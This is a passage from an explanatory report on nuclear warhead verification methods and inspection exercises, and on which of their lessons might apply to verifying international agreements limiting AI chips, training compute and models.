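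So far this exists only as a simulation. The simulated warhead contained 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One fake used uranium enriched to only 49 percent, and another contained 4 kilograms less uranium. The fakes produced noticeably fewer neutrons. Lyu and colleagues report that the network can detect them but give no error rates.

Lyu and colleagues also tested loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead, and the network accepted these as genuine. They count this as a success, because a network that cannot distinguish a warhead from loose pieces does not reveal the design. But it is a serious weakness for a treaty. The network in effect tests only mass and enrichment, so a host with spare uranium could pass without giving up a weapon.

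The claim of zero knowledge is doubtful too. The plate hides the shape, but the total number of neutrons still depends on the amount of uranium-235. The inspectors feed the readings into the program themselves, so they could presumably use the same simulations to estimate that amount. The network also needs a computer that both sides trust, which the bubble detectors had made unnecessary.

### What the two sides must still assume

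The Princeton and MIT methods depend on a genuine reference item, just as template matching does. Neither requires the two sides to store a template for years, but the reference item has to be available, under seal, whenever inspectors want another comparison at a new angle. That could be difficult if the reference item is a warhead from a missile that the host wants back.

Inspectors also have to assume that two items which match at the chosen angles have the same shape, which is not always true. Two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different diameters can give the same signal when a narrow beam passes through their centres, however the inspectors rotate them. Engel and Danagoulian suggest also moving the items sideways by a random distance. They cite earlier work which found that two or three random angles are enough, but call for more research to prove that no other combination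 of materials and shapes could give the same signal. The items would be in closed boxes, so the two sides would have to line them up by marks on the outside. A genuine item that the host placed differently from the reference item would fail the test and might expose part of its design.

Finally, the host has to keep its preloads and filters secret. An inspector who learned that a detector held 600 bubbles before the measurement could subtract that from the total of 1,000 and learn that the warhead added 400. In the Princeton procedure, the detectors therefore stay covered until the exposure is over, and inspectors may only count bubbles, not, for example, test the tubes for radioactivity left by the preload. Inspectors also need safeguards, because they do not see the host prepare the detectors. They take some of the detectors home to check, monitor the neutron source with their own counter,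 and can have used detectors cleared and exposed again to make sure they still work.

The host has to keep the preloads and the filter's thickness secret long after the inspection. A complete set of preloads is a negative image of the warhead, so anyone who obtained the host's records could reconstruct the image without having seen an inspection. With a filter, the inspectors take home a spectrum they cannot interpret, but if they learned the filter's thickness twenty years later, they could work out from the spectrum what the warhead contained.

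## If the methods exist, why has no treaty used them?

Since 2008, several governments have practised inspecting the storage or dismantlement of warheads, using stand-ins for the weapons. They found that hosts and inspectors can work together inside a secure site, but that a small mistake can break the chain of custody. No exercise has shown that inspectors could tell a genuine warhead from a convincing fake.

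These technical gaps are only part of the reason. Under the treaties signed so far, inspectors did not need to identify warheads, and a host country has reasons to fear inspections even if they reveal nothing about its weapon designs.

### One bomb in Torland

In June 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom held an exercise in verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. Norwegian specialists played the fictional Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its last ten "Odin" bombs. British specialists played inspectors from the fictional Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The two countries swapped their real positions partly to reduce the risk of spreading weapon secrets and partly to see the problem from each other's side. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

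The inspectors first searched the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material and put seals around the area. Over several days, Torland's technicians took the bomb apart in stages and presented the nuclear part in a series of sealed containers. The instrument that the two countries had designed together confirmed the declared material all four times the teams used it. The inspectors checked the other containers with ordinary detectors without an information barrier, since they only had to show that nothing radioactive was inside. Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue to each one and photographed the random pattern. They later switched between old and new photographs on a screen to spot any change.

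The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the item Torland called an Odin had gone through the whole process. But some seals had peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Torland had covered some of the tools, and the covers could have hidden a shielded container. Torland was also short of staff, so inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

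Both sides thought they had settled most of the rules during a first visit in December 2008, but many details still needed negotiation. The inspectors kept asking for more than the agreement allowed, and the hosts became firmer in response. The hosts also realised that answers that were harmless individually might be sensitive together. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them.

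The exercise could not establish that the object was an Odin in the first place, a difficulty the two countries call the "initialisation problem". The instrument could detect the notional plutonium, but it could not check its mass because Torland had not declared one. Torland provided some documents with serial numbers and dates, but these had limited value without measurements to support them.

The teams noticed several moments when the host could have diverted material. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it could not have predicted them. That is reasonable for a single bomb, but a host that dismantled hundreds at the same plant would have time to learn where inspectors tended to make mistakes.

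### Four countries at an old bomb store

In October 2017, the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden held a larger exercise, LETTERPRESS, at RAF Honington, a British air base that once stored nuclear weapons. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says the exercise covered the stage between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement. Participants followed warheads through storage and transport, and tested ways to confirm that the site's declaration was complete. They also practised inspecting warheads that would stay in service, which is harder for the host because it still depends on them. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes the objects planned for the exercise as "non-proliferative but representative", meaning they would resemble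 the real items without revealing weapon secrets.

*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports the "in-play success" of a multinational inspection body to which states with and without nuclear weapons contributed. This is good evidence that such a team can work together on a military site, but it does not measure how often the team would detect a violation. The United States and the United Kingdom had already held joint exercises and measurement campaigns between 2000 and 2015 (US Department of Energy, *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, 2017).

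The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), launched in 2014, has involved many more countries. By late 2017 it had 26, plus the European Union and the Vatican, according to Hiroshima Report's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* (2018). NTI (2017) reports that its members decided to start with what they considered the hardest task, dismantling one warhead and storing its nuclear material and explosives. They later tested a wide range of detectors in Mol, Belgium, and developed scenarios for exercises.

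### Why the Jülich inspection failed

France and Germany organised two of these exercises, both called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. The first, in September 2019, involved about 30 experts from 13 countries, according to Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. It focused on procedures. The second, from 4 to 8 April 2022, had participants from 11 countries and used more advanced equipment.

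Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong. In the scenario, the fictional state Ipindovia was cutting its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, and inspectors had already verified several dismantlements. The teams used a mixture of californium-252 and barium-133 to imitate about 50 grams of plutonium. They assumed that Ipindovia had already removed the explosives, because the building was unsuitable for simulating their removal.

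On the fourth day, the teams searched the dismantlement room with neutron detectors and a gamma-ray camera. They used TRIS, the American template instrument, to check that the item was the same one as before. The hosts then carried out the pretend dismantlement behind closed doors. Under the plan, the teams would then put an electronic fibre-optic seal on the container of nuclear material before anyone moved it.

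Instead, a host suggested sealing the container in the equipment room. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader, so the container travelled unsealed into a room that nobody had searched for hidden sources. Only one inspector went with it, along with several hosts. One of the two cameras covering the room then stopped working for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also malfunctioned, and technicians brought in a spare without declaring it authenticated.

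When the inspectors reviewed the video, they could not rule out that a host who had leaned over the container had taken something out, or that somebody had stuck nuclear material to the cart underneath. They could not use TRIS to check either possibility, because the teams made their first template of this container only after these events. On the last day, the inspectors announced that they could not confirm the dismantlement.

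The hosts were sure that nothing had gone missing. They had suggested the other room because they wrongly thought the procedure required a camera terminal there. The independent evaluators mainly blamed poor preparation. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and several participants were new to verification. The evaluators wanted inspectors to always work in pairs and both teams to follow the written procedures more strictly, whereas after the 2019 exercise, evaluators had asked for more flexibility.

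The system worked in the sense that the inspectors noticed the break and refused to vouch for the result. But a host cannot dismantle the same warhead again so that they can repeat the inspection. If the same thing happened in one of every 20 dismantlements, Ipindovia would finish its reductions with 25 unresolved cases, and its rivals might suspect a stolen pit in each. A single exercise with novices does not establish how often this would happen, and trained teams should do better.

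### What a stand-in cannot prove

Cobalt, californium and barium are useful for practising custody because they set off the detectors. They are a much weaker test of whether the detectors would work on a warhead, where kilograms of plutonium or uranium absorb much of their own radiation and explosives scatter the neutrons. In the 2022 exercise, TRIS only had to identify an item it had measured before, and was not tested on an object built to imitate that item.

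A stand-in also contains no secrets, so Torland's and Ipindovia's officials could grant extra requests without fear of prison or of helping an enemy, and they generally cooperated. A real weapons laboratory would probably refuse more often. The hosts in these exercises had no reason to spend years preparing a deception. When American officials did prepare fake weapons for the 1967 field test, inspectors missed many of them.

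Russia and China did not help organise any of these exercises. The last joint work with Russia on an instrument for real weapon material was the 2009 trial in Sarov, so most of the experience since then comes from work among countries that trust one another. A wider effort may begin in 2027, when, according to Mayhew and colleagues, the United Nations expects a group of technical experts on disarmament verification to start work, following a 2024 General Assembly resolution.

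### No treaty needed to identify a warhead

States could have accepted imperfect instruments if they had badly wanted an agreement that depended on them, but they mostly had other goals. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the treaties between Washington and Moscow aimed to prevent a surprise attack and slow the arms race. A warhead in a depot could not take part in a surprise attack, so negotiators counted missiles, submarines and bombers. Satellites and other intelligence were enough to verify the agreements of the 1970s without sending inspectors.

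An opportunity came in March 1997, when Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki that a third START treaty should cover warhead stockpiles and the destruction of warheads. They planned to negotiate it once START II took effect, but START II never did. In May 2002 the two countries instead signed an agreement with no verification provisions of its own. Russia abandoned START II the following month, after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. By then, American and Russian laboratories were demonstrating instruments to each other, but there was no longer any prospect of the treaty that would have used them.

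The Trilateral Initiative, which would have put weapon material under IAEA monitoring, ended the same year, although its experts had produced a workable approach for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues, one of whom took part in the talks, attribute its end to a loss of political momentum and to the unresolved questions of how inspectors could authenticate the equipment and how to make the removal of material from weapons irreversible. If a state could later withdraw its plutonium from monitoring and build new warheads, years of inspections would have achieved little.

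The political cause looks stronger, though it is hard to say how much each cause mattered. Solving the authentication problem would not have obliged either government to put classified material under IAEA monitoring, and neither did so even after Russian engineers finished the plutonium instrument and showed it to American observers in 2009.

Money also influenced what states accepted. Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, which began in 1993, Russia diluted uranium from weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors visited sites, took measurements, checked paperwork and monitored the process continuously. Russia had a commercial reason to cooperate, and nobody had to examine a warhead. A separate agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium collapsed in 2016 after high costs and disputes over the method.

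RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* surveyed European specialists, who thought the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty should make political obstacles to disarmament its top priority, ahead of technical ones. This is only weak evidence about why earlier efforts failed, because it reflects what the specialists wanted diplomats to work on.

### When inspection itself is dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a more general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They start from a puzzle. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should often prefer an agreement that keeps the balance between them the same but lets both spend less. Such agreements have nevertheless been rare throughout history. Their argument has four main steps:

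1. Each side could gain by cheating, so neither will limit its weapons unless it can detect violations in time to respond.
2. To detect violations, each side needs to see some of the other's military activity.
3. The same access can show where the other side's forces are, how it protects them and when they are weak, which would help in planning an attack.
4. Some agreements therefore need more openness than one of the sides can safely allow, and they fail even if both sides honestly want limits.

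In simplified form, let *a* be the least access that would reassure the inspectors, and *s* the most access that the host can allow without becoming too vulnerable. The two sides can agree only if *a* ≤ *s*. Trust alone does not ensure this, because even a host that believed its rival had no plans to attack would worry about what a later government might do with information from the inspections.

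Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The history of nuclear testing also fits. Mayhew and colleagues recount how the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they instead banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

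Putin's suspension of New START in February 2023 is harder to interpret. He complained at the time that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases after helping Ukraine to attack them. The fear he described is the one in Coe and Vaynman's third step. But Russia had already refused inspections on other grounds, including visas and sanctions, and a government that only wanted to pressure Washington could have made the same complaint.

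The theory is hard to test because outsiders can rarely measure how much exposure a state could safely accept. After any failed negotiation, they can claim that the treaty would have required more than that. The amount also changes with politics. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections for decades before it allowed Americans to live outside one of its missile factories. Coe and Vaynman's argument explains why hosts resist particular kinds of access more convincingly than it predicts which treaties will fail.

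### What the technical methods protect

Most of the measurement methods protect the design of a warhead. Coe and Vaynman's argument is mainly about exposure to attack, and knowing where the weapons are would usually help an attacker more than knowing a pit's dimensions.

| What an inspection could expose | Possible protection | What inspectors may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead design | Information barriers, physical cryptography, zero-knowledge measurement | Very little, if the equipment works as agreed |
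| Locations | Sealed declarations that the host opens a few at a time | Every location they visit |
| Routines | Escorts, covers, fixed routes, limits on notes and photographs | Guard arrangements, transport methods, how long each job takes |
| Readiness | Delayed reports, limits on the number of visits | How many weapons are under repair or away from their bases |

Sealed declarations protect a large arsenal better than a small one. Suppose a tenth of the entries in a state's declaration are false and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. They would need to open 22 entries on a list of 1,500, or 1.5 percent, but 18 on a list of 50, or 36 percent. After a single round of inspections, the smaller state would have revealed to a rival where more than a third of its weapons were.

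The exposure also accumulates. If inspectors open 100 of 1,500 records at random each year and the warheads stay in place, they will have seen about half of the locations after ten years. A host can move its warheads between inspections, but every journey carries a risk of accident or theft.

Routines and readiness are harder to disguise because inspectors learn about them by being present. A host also has to stop moving weapons when inspectors name a depot. This would be a minor inconvenience in peacetime, but in a crisis the host might want to scatter its warheads quickly. Its rival could choose that moment to ask for a visit. Remote systems only partly avoid the problem. If a host sent a cryptographic update after every movement, a sudden rise in updates could reveal that it was preparing its forces, even though nobody could read them. It could send updates on a fixed schedule instead,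 but inspectors would then learn of changes later.

How serious this trade-off is depends on which weapons the host is counting on to survive an attack. The United States and Russia can both rely on submarines at sea, so the trade-off alone does not explain well why they have never agreed to count all their warheads. It better explains the caution of a state with a smaller arsenal, such as China.

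### Counting the material instead

States could avoid the difficulty of measuring warheads by limiting something else. In a 2019 article in the Nonproliferation Review, Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed "deferred verification". A state first declares all its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including how much is in its weapons programme. Inspectors check the material outside the programme using the established methods for civilian material. They do not check the material inside the programme until the state has dismantled the weapons and taken the material out.

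Suppose a state declares 100 tonnes of plutonium, 40 of them in weapons. Inspectors verify the other 60 straight away. Whenever the state dismantles warheads, it converts their plutonium into an unclassified form and hands it over for inspectors to weigh. By the time the state has given up its last weapon, inspectors should have weighed all 40 tonnes. They never need to confirm that an object is a warhead, so they need no information barrier or reference item. Dismantling fake warheads would not help the state, because inspectors would credit it only for real plutonium.

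The assurance comes late, and for years, perhaps decades, inspectors would have only the host's word for the 40 tonnes. The method also counts material, not weapons, so it could not verify a treaty that let each side keep 500 warheads. It suits a state that intends to disarm completely, or a treaty that ends the production of weapon material.

Even at the end, inspectors would have to trust the original total. If the host had made 101 tonnes and hidden one, the 40 tonnes would still match what was promised. At 4 kilograms per device, the hidden tonne would be enough for 250 devices. An honest state could also be wrong by a tonne if its old production records were accurate to only 1 percent.

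South Africa is the closest precedent. It dismantled its few weapons by itself and only then invited inspectors, who had to work out whether it had declared everything. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the IAEA received access "any time, anywhere" and reconstructed the programme's history. South Africa could be this open because it had no nuclear forces left to protect. A state still reducing its arsenal would find such access much more threatening.

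### Checking that a place is empty

Inspectors can also verify that a site has no nuclear weapons. Podvig has developed this idea at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), especially for tactical weapons. For example, two states might agree to move such weapons from bases near a border to central depots. Inspectors would visit the bases to confirm that no nuclear weapons remained, but would not visit the depots.

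In March 2023, UNIDIR tried out such an inspection at a military site in Menzingen, Switzerland, with the Swiss armed forces and outside scientists. The team practised procedures, including radiation measurements on containers, for a storage site that the host had declared free of nuclear weapons. As with the neutron checks under New START, the host can allow a thorough examination because the objects are not nuclear.

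The approach is less intrusive for the forces that matter most, because the host never has to open its real storage sites. It would also be much easier to start, since the instruments already exist and the two sides wouldn't need to agree on attributes or templates.

But even if inspectors find a bunker empty, the host might have moved the weapons to an undeclared site, and the method doesn't limit how many it keeps in depots. The host could also drive the weapons back to the base within days of the inspectors leaving, so the agreement would mainly provide warning time, and only if inspectors returned often or left sensors behind. Neutron detectors could also miss a shielded or all-uranium weapon. The Menzingen team faced none of these difficulties in full, because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and nobody was trying to hide one.

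### Inspection from orbit

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has proposed replacing some on-site inspections with cooperative monitoring by satellite. Ordinary satellite surveillance relies on what each side can see without the other's help. Under the proposal, the host country would, for example, open the hatch of a chosen missile silo as a satellite passed overhead. Because inspectors would not enter the country for these checks, the host would not have to worry about what they might overhear or pick up there.

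Past treaties used parts of this approach. They barred each side from deliberately hiding objects from the other's satellites, and START allowed a country to ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open. The host also reveals little new about where its silos are, because silos do not move and rivals already know their locations. This approach is probably the alternative to measuring warheads that best fits the present lack of inspections, since both sides could begin with the satellites they have.

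It works much less well for anything a host can move or keep under a roof. Mobile missiles would have to come out of hiding to be counted, which is the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. A host could move a missile between two satellite passes and display it twice, unless both sides agreed to a freeze or the satellites photographed many places at almost the same time. Clouds would interfere with ordinary photographs but not with radar images, which are harder to interpret.

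The largest gap is in counting the warheads themselves. A photograph of an open silo can show that a missile is there, but not how many warheads are under its nose cone. If a host declared 400 missiles with one warhead each, and each missile had room for three, it could add 800 warheads without changing anything a satellite would see. To find them, an inspector would have to go to the base and count.

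## Which parts of warhead verification carry over to AI agreements?

Nuclear treaties limited missiles and bombers first because inspectors could count them, and left warheads for later. An AI agreement could likewise start with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs in large numbers, which inspectors could count much as they once counted missiles. Checking what the chips compute would be harder. It resembles confirming that an object is a warhead, which no treaty has yet attempted.

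### What an AI agreement might limit

An agreement could cap the number of chips a country holds, the computing power it uses to train a model, or the models it puts into use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would cover quite ordinary systems, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

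Other rules might limit what a model can do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that developers must stop training a model once it reaches a certain level on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The host's most valuable secret would be a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A state that copied the weights would have a working model, whereas one that learned a warhead's design would still have to build the warhead. The host would also want to protect its code, its training methods, and the data of the people and companies that use its chips. If its armed forces ran models in the same data centres, it would want to hide what those models were used for.

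### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not inspections. They held their first dialogue on it during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November.

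Before the Shenzhen summit that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

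The understanding about military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In early December, Trump and Xi were preparing to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami.

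Warhead verification offers little help with a promise of this kind. Inspectors could count the computers in a command post, but they would have to watch how a rival's forces fight to learn whether an officer really makes the decisions. Fujimoto and Benz say there is also no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They think it may be too early for limits on AI, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The incident channel is one such measure. Military contacts have grown too. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that in November officers from the two countries discussed crisis communications and unsafe encounters.

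### Baker's case for starting early

Baker examined three types of nuclear agreement to assess whether verifying an AI agreement would be harder than the nuclear verification problems states have already solved.

| Type of agreement | How states check it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them | International inspectors audit declared nuclear material and investigate suspected secret sites, often after tips from intelligence agencies | An early system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities; the stronger one that followed has had no known major failure |
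| Limits on American and Russian weapons | Satellites, and under later treaties also data exchanges and on-site inspections | Both sides mostly complied |
| Bans on nuclear tests | Distant sensors, including about 300 international stations, detect signs of an explosion | No clear violations |

The strongest system of each type detected every publicly known serious violation. This record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few violations and would omit any that nobody discovered. If the record includes three, a system with a two-in-three chance of catching each one would still have had a 30 percent chance of catching them all.

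Baker then considered rules on training large models, which inspectors would check with the help of mechanisms built into the chips. He expected three main obstacles, and found a nuclear precedent for overcoming each:

1. Hosts would worry about secrecy. But nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.
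2. Verification would cost money and interrupt work. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as non-proliferation inspections, or less.
3. Inspectors would have no legal authority or precedent to build on. But the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

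He concluded that states could reduce these obstacles to a level they had managed before if they prepared. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. States would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could quickly extend later. Iraq shows why the second step matters, because governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's powers only after the country had come close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection.

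This argument has two weaknesses. Baker matches each obstacle with a nuclear agreement that overcame something similar, but an AI agreement would face all three together. More importantly, none of the verification systems he cites confirmed that an object was a warhead. Inspectors counted missiles and audited civilian material, and sensors detected explosions. His examples are therefore good evidence that states could count chips, but much weaker evidence that they could check secret computations, which would depend on methods that did not yet exist when Baker wrote.

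### Four possible counterparts

The table pairs the main methods of warhead verification with possible uses in an AI agreement. The first pairing comes from published proposals. The other three are extrapolations from how the nuclear methods work.

| Warhead method | AI counterpart | Main difficulty | Origin of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of warheads | Register of AI chips | Finding chips that the host left off | Scher and colleagues; Baker |
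| Attribute test | Checking a declared property of a workload, such as training compute below 10^24 FLOP | Getting a measurement that the host cannot falsify | Extrapolation (the threshold is from Scher and colleagues) |
| Template comparison | Checking that a model in use is identical to an approved one | Showing that the chips really run that model | Extrapolation |
| Information barrier | A sealed room in which inspectors test a model and learn only the agreed result | Trusting the computers in the room | Extrapolation |

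A limit on training compute would suit an attribute test well, because the two sides could publish the threshold and inspectors would need to learn only whether a training run was above or below it. However, compute would be hard to measure after the run. Plutonium emits radiation for thousands of years, so inspectors can measure a warhead whenever the host presents it, whereas a chip that has finished a computation emits nothing that would identify the computation. Inspectors would need reliable records from the time of the run, or a device that monitored the run as it happened.

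Templates could be matched more exactly for models than for warheads. Inspectors have to allow for small differences between genuine warheads, but copies of a model are identical, and a hash would reveal a change to a single weight. However, developers update their models often, and every update would need a new approval. The reference item would also be harder to trust. A reference warhead only has to be a real warhead, whereas inspectors would approve a reference model based on tests that might have missed a dangerous ability.

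As with the warhead instrument, the two sides would have to settle who handles the equipment in the sealed room last. Physicists made their instruments easier to trust by using a 1970s processor, or none. That would not work for testing large AI models, which need modern chips with billions of transistors. But because AI servers are mass-produced, inspectors could still pick a few at random from hundreds and take them apart, which would be far too expensive with germanium detectors. Even then, they might miss a change inside a chip.

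### Counting chips

Inspectors could count new chips more easily than old ones. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so Scher and colleagues propose tracking the chips from production onwards and trying to prevent smuggling. This is similar to watching the factory gate at Votkinsk, which every missile had to pass through on its way out. A register could list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip.

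Companies have already sold many AI chips that aren't listed in any register. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police find them by combining sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. Owners would then have to move their chips to monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

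Once a register existed, inspectors could test it by sampling, using the same formula as for warheads. They would have better access to each item than they do with warheads, since they could open a server, read the serial numbers and run a test program. If a host considered the locations sensitive, it could use a sealed declaration. Keeping locations secret would probably matter less than for warheads, because a large data centre is hard to hide.

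The register would also have to show who was using each chip. AsiaOne reported that three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A register that listed only locations would count rented chips towards the limit of the country where they were installed, not the country using them. To correct this, cloud companies would have to tell inspectors who their customers were, which is part of the information a host would want to protect.

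### Chips left off the list

Undeclared chips would be the counterpart of undeclared warheads, and sampling the register would not reveal them either.

How many would matter depends on the rule. Suppose an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second during training, about half its rated speed. To reach Scher and colleagues' upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a host would need

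10^24 / (5 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 230 chips.

At the 2025 price, these would cost about $7 million. With their servers, they would draw roughly 300 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary buildings. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier AI development takes thousands of chips. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would stand out because it would use more than 100 megawatts, but their limit is so far below the frontier that a much smaller site could break it. Under the same assumptions, a permitted group of 16 chips would take about four years to reach the upper limit but only two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which training needs approval.

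Production records could narrow the search. If manufacturers had shipped a million chips to a country and its register listed 990,000, inspectors would ask about the other 10,000. Some would have failed and been scrapped. But if the records were accurate to only 1 percent, the whole gap could be an error, or 10,000 chips could really be missing, enough for more than 40 such training runs at once. Inspectors have the same problem when they compare a state's plutonium with its old production records. Chip records have the advantage of being recent and belonging mostly to the companies that sell chips, not to the government under inspection.

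### Does the comparison hold?

A host can copy a model but not a warhead. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a host promised to delete a model, inspectors could watch the host erase one copy and never learn whether it had another. AI agreements therefore have no real counterpart to watching a host dismantle a warhead. Limits on chips partly make up for this, because a copied model is useless without chips to run it, but a host needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it.

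The computing power needed for a given ability also falls as developers find better methods. Suppose it halves every year. A model that now takes 230 chips to train in 100 days would take about 14 after four years, fewer than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep. To address this, they would restrict research into better training methods and lower the thresholds if necessary. But no instrument can detect a new algorithm, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

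Most chips have lawful uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A cap on the total number of chips would avoid the need to check how they are used, but it would also restrict hospitals and businesses. The closest nuclear precedent is civilian uranium, which power stations may use under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors can weigh the uranium to see whether any is missing, but counting chips would not reveal forbidden work, because the chips used for it stay in their racks.

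Private ownership is a more familiar difficulty. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have much less control over the companies that develop AI. But Soviet inspectors lived outside a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules, and chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial factories. These cases suggest that governments can make companies accept inspectors, though they do not show that a company would let inspectors near secrets that a rival could copy in minutes.

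Fujimoto and Benz see a deeper difference in what inspectors can measure. Arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, such as the neutron readings that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether a model will cause harm. Researchers are trying to explain how models work from their internal structure, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. Fujimoto and Benz also compare military AI with biology, and expect software to be even harder to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, because many governments and companies are involved, research has spread around the world, and most of it has peaceful uses.

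Defenders of chip limits can reply that large-scale training needs scarce and expensive hardware, whereas much biological research does not. This is a good reply for the largest models, but it weakens whenever developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

Neither McNamara nor Fujimoto and Benz reject arms control for AI. McNamara reports critics' view that nuclear comparisons distract from what is new about AI, but argues that rivals could still borrow the Cold War practice of reducing risks in matched steps. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to study whether limits on computing power would work if they applied only to military systems. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but they have not tested this. Inspectors would also have to separate military from civilian computing, which is becoming harder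 as defence contractors adopt commercial models.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies to critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a sound reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that a particular method, such as chain of custody, would work on software.

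### Who would inspect?

At a 2026 workshop organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 past agreements. When a two-party agreement used inspectors, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Agreements among many states used an international organisation's inspectors 47 percent of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

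Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body for AI that would continuously monitor data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. The body might struggle to recruit, because international weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It would also have to revise its procedures constantly, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

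If the first agreement were between only the United States and China, past practice suggests that each would inspect the other. That would avoid the need for a new organisation, but each would be opening its data centres to inspectors from the country with the most to gain from its secrets.

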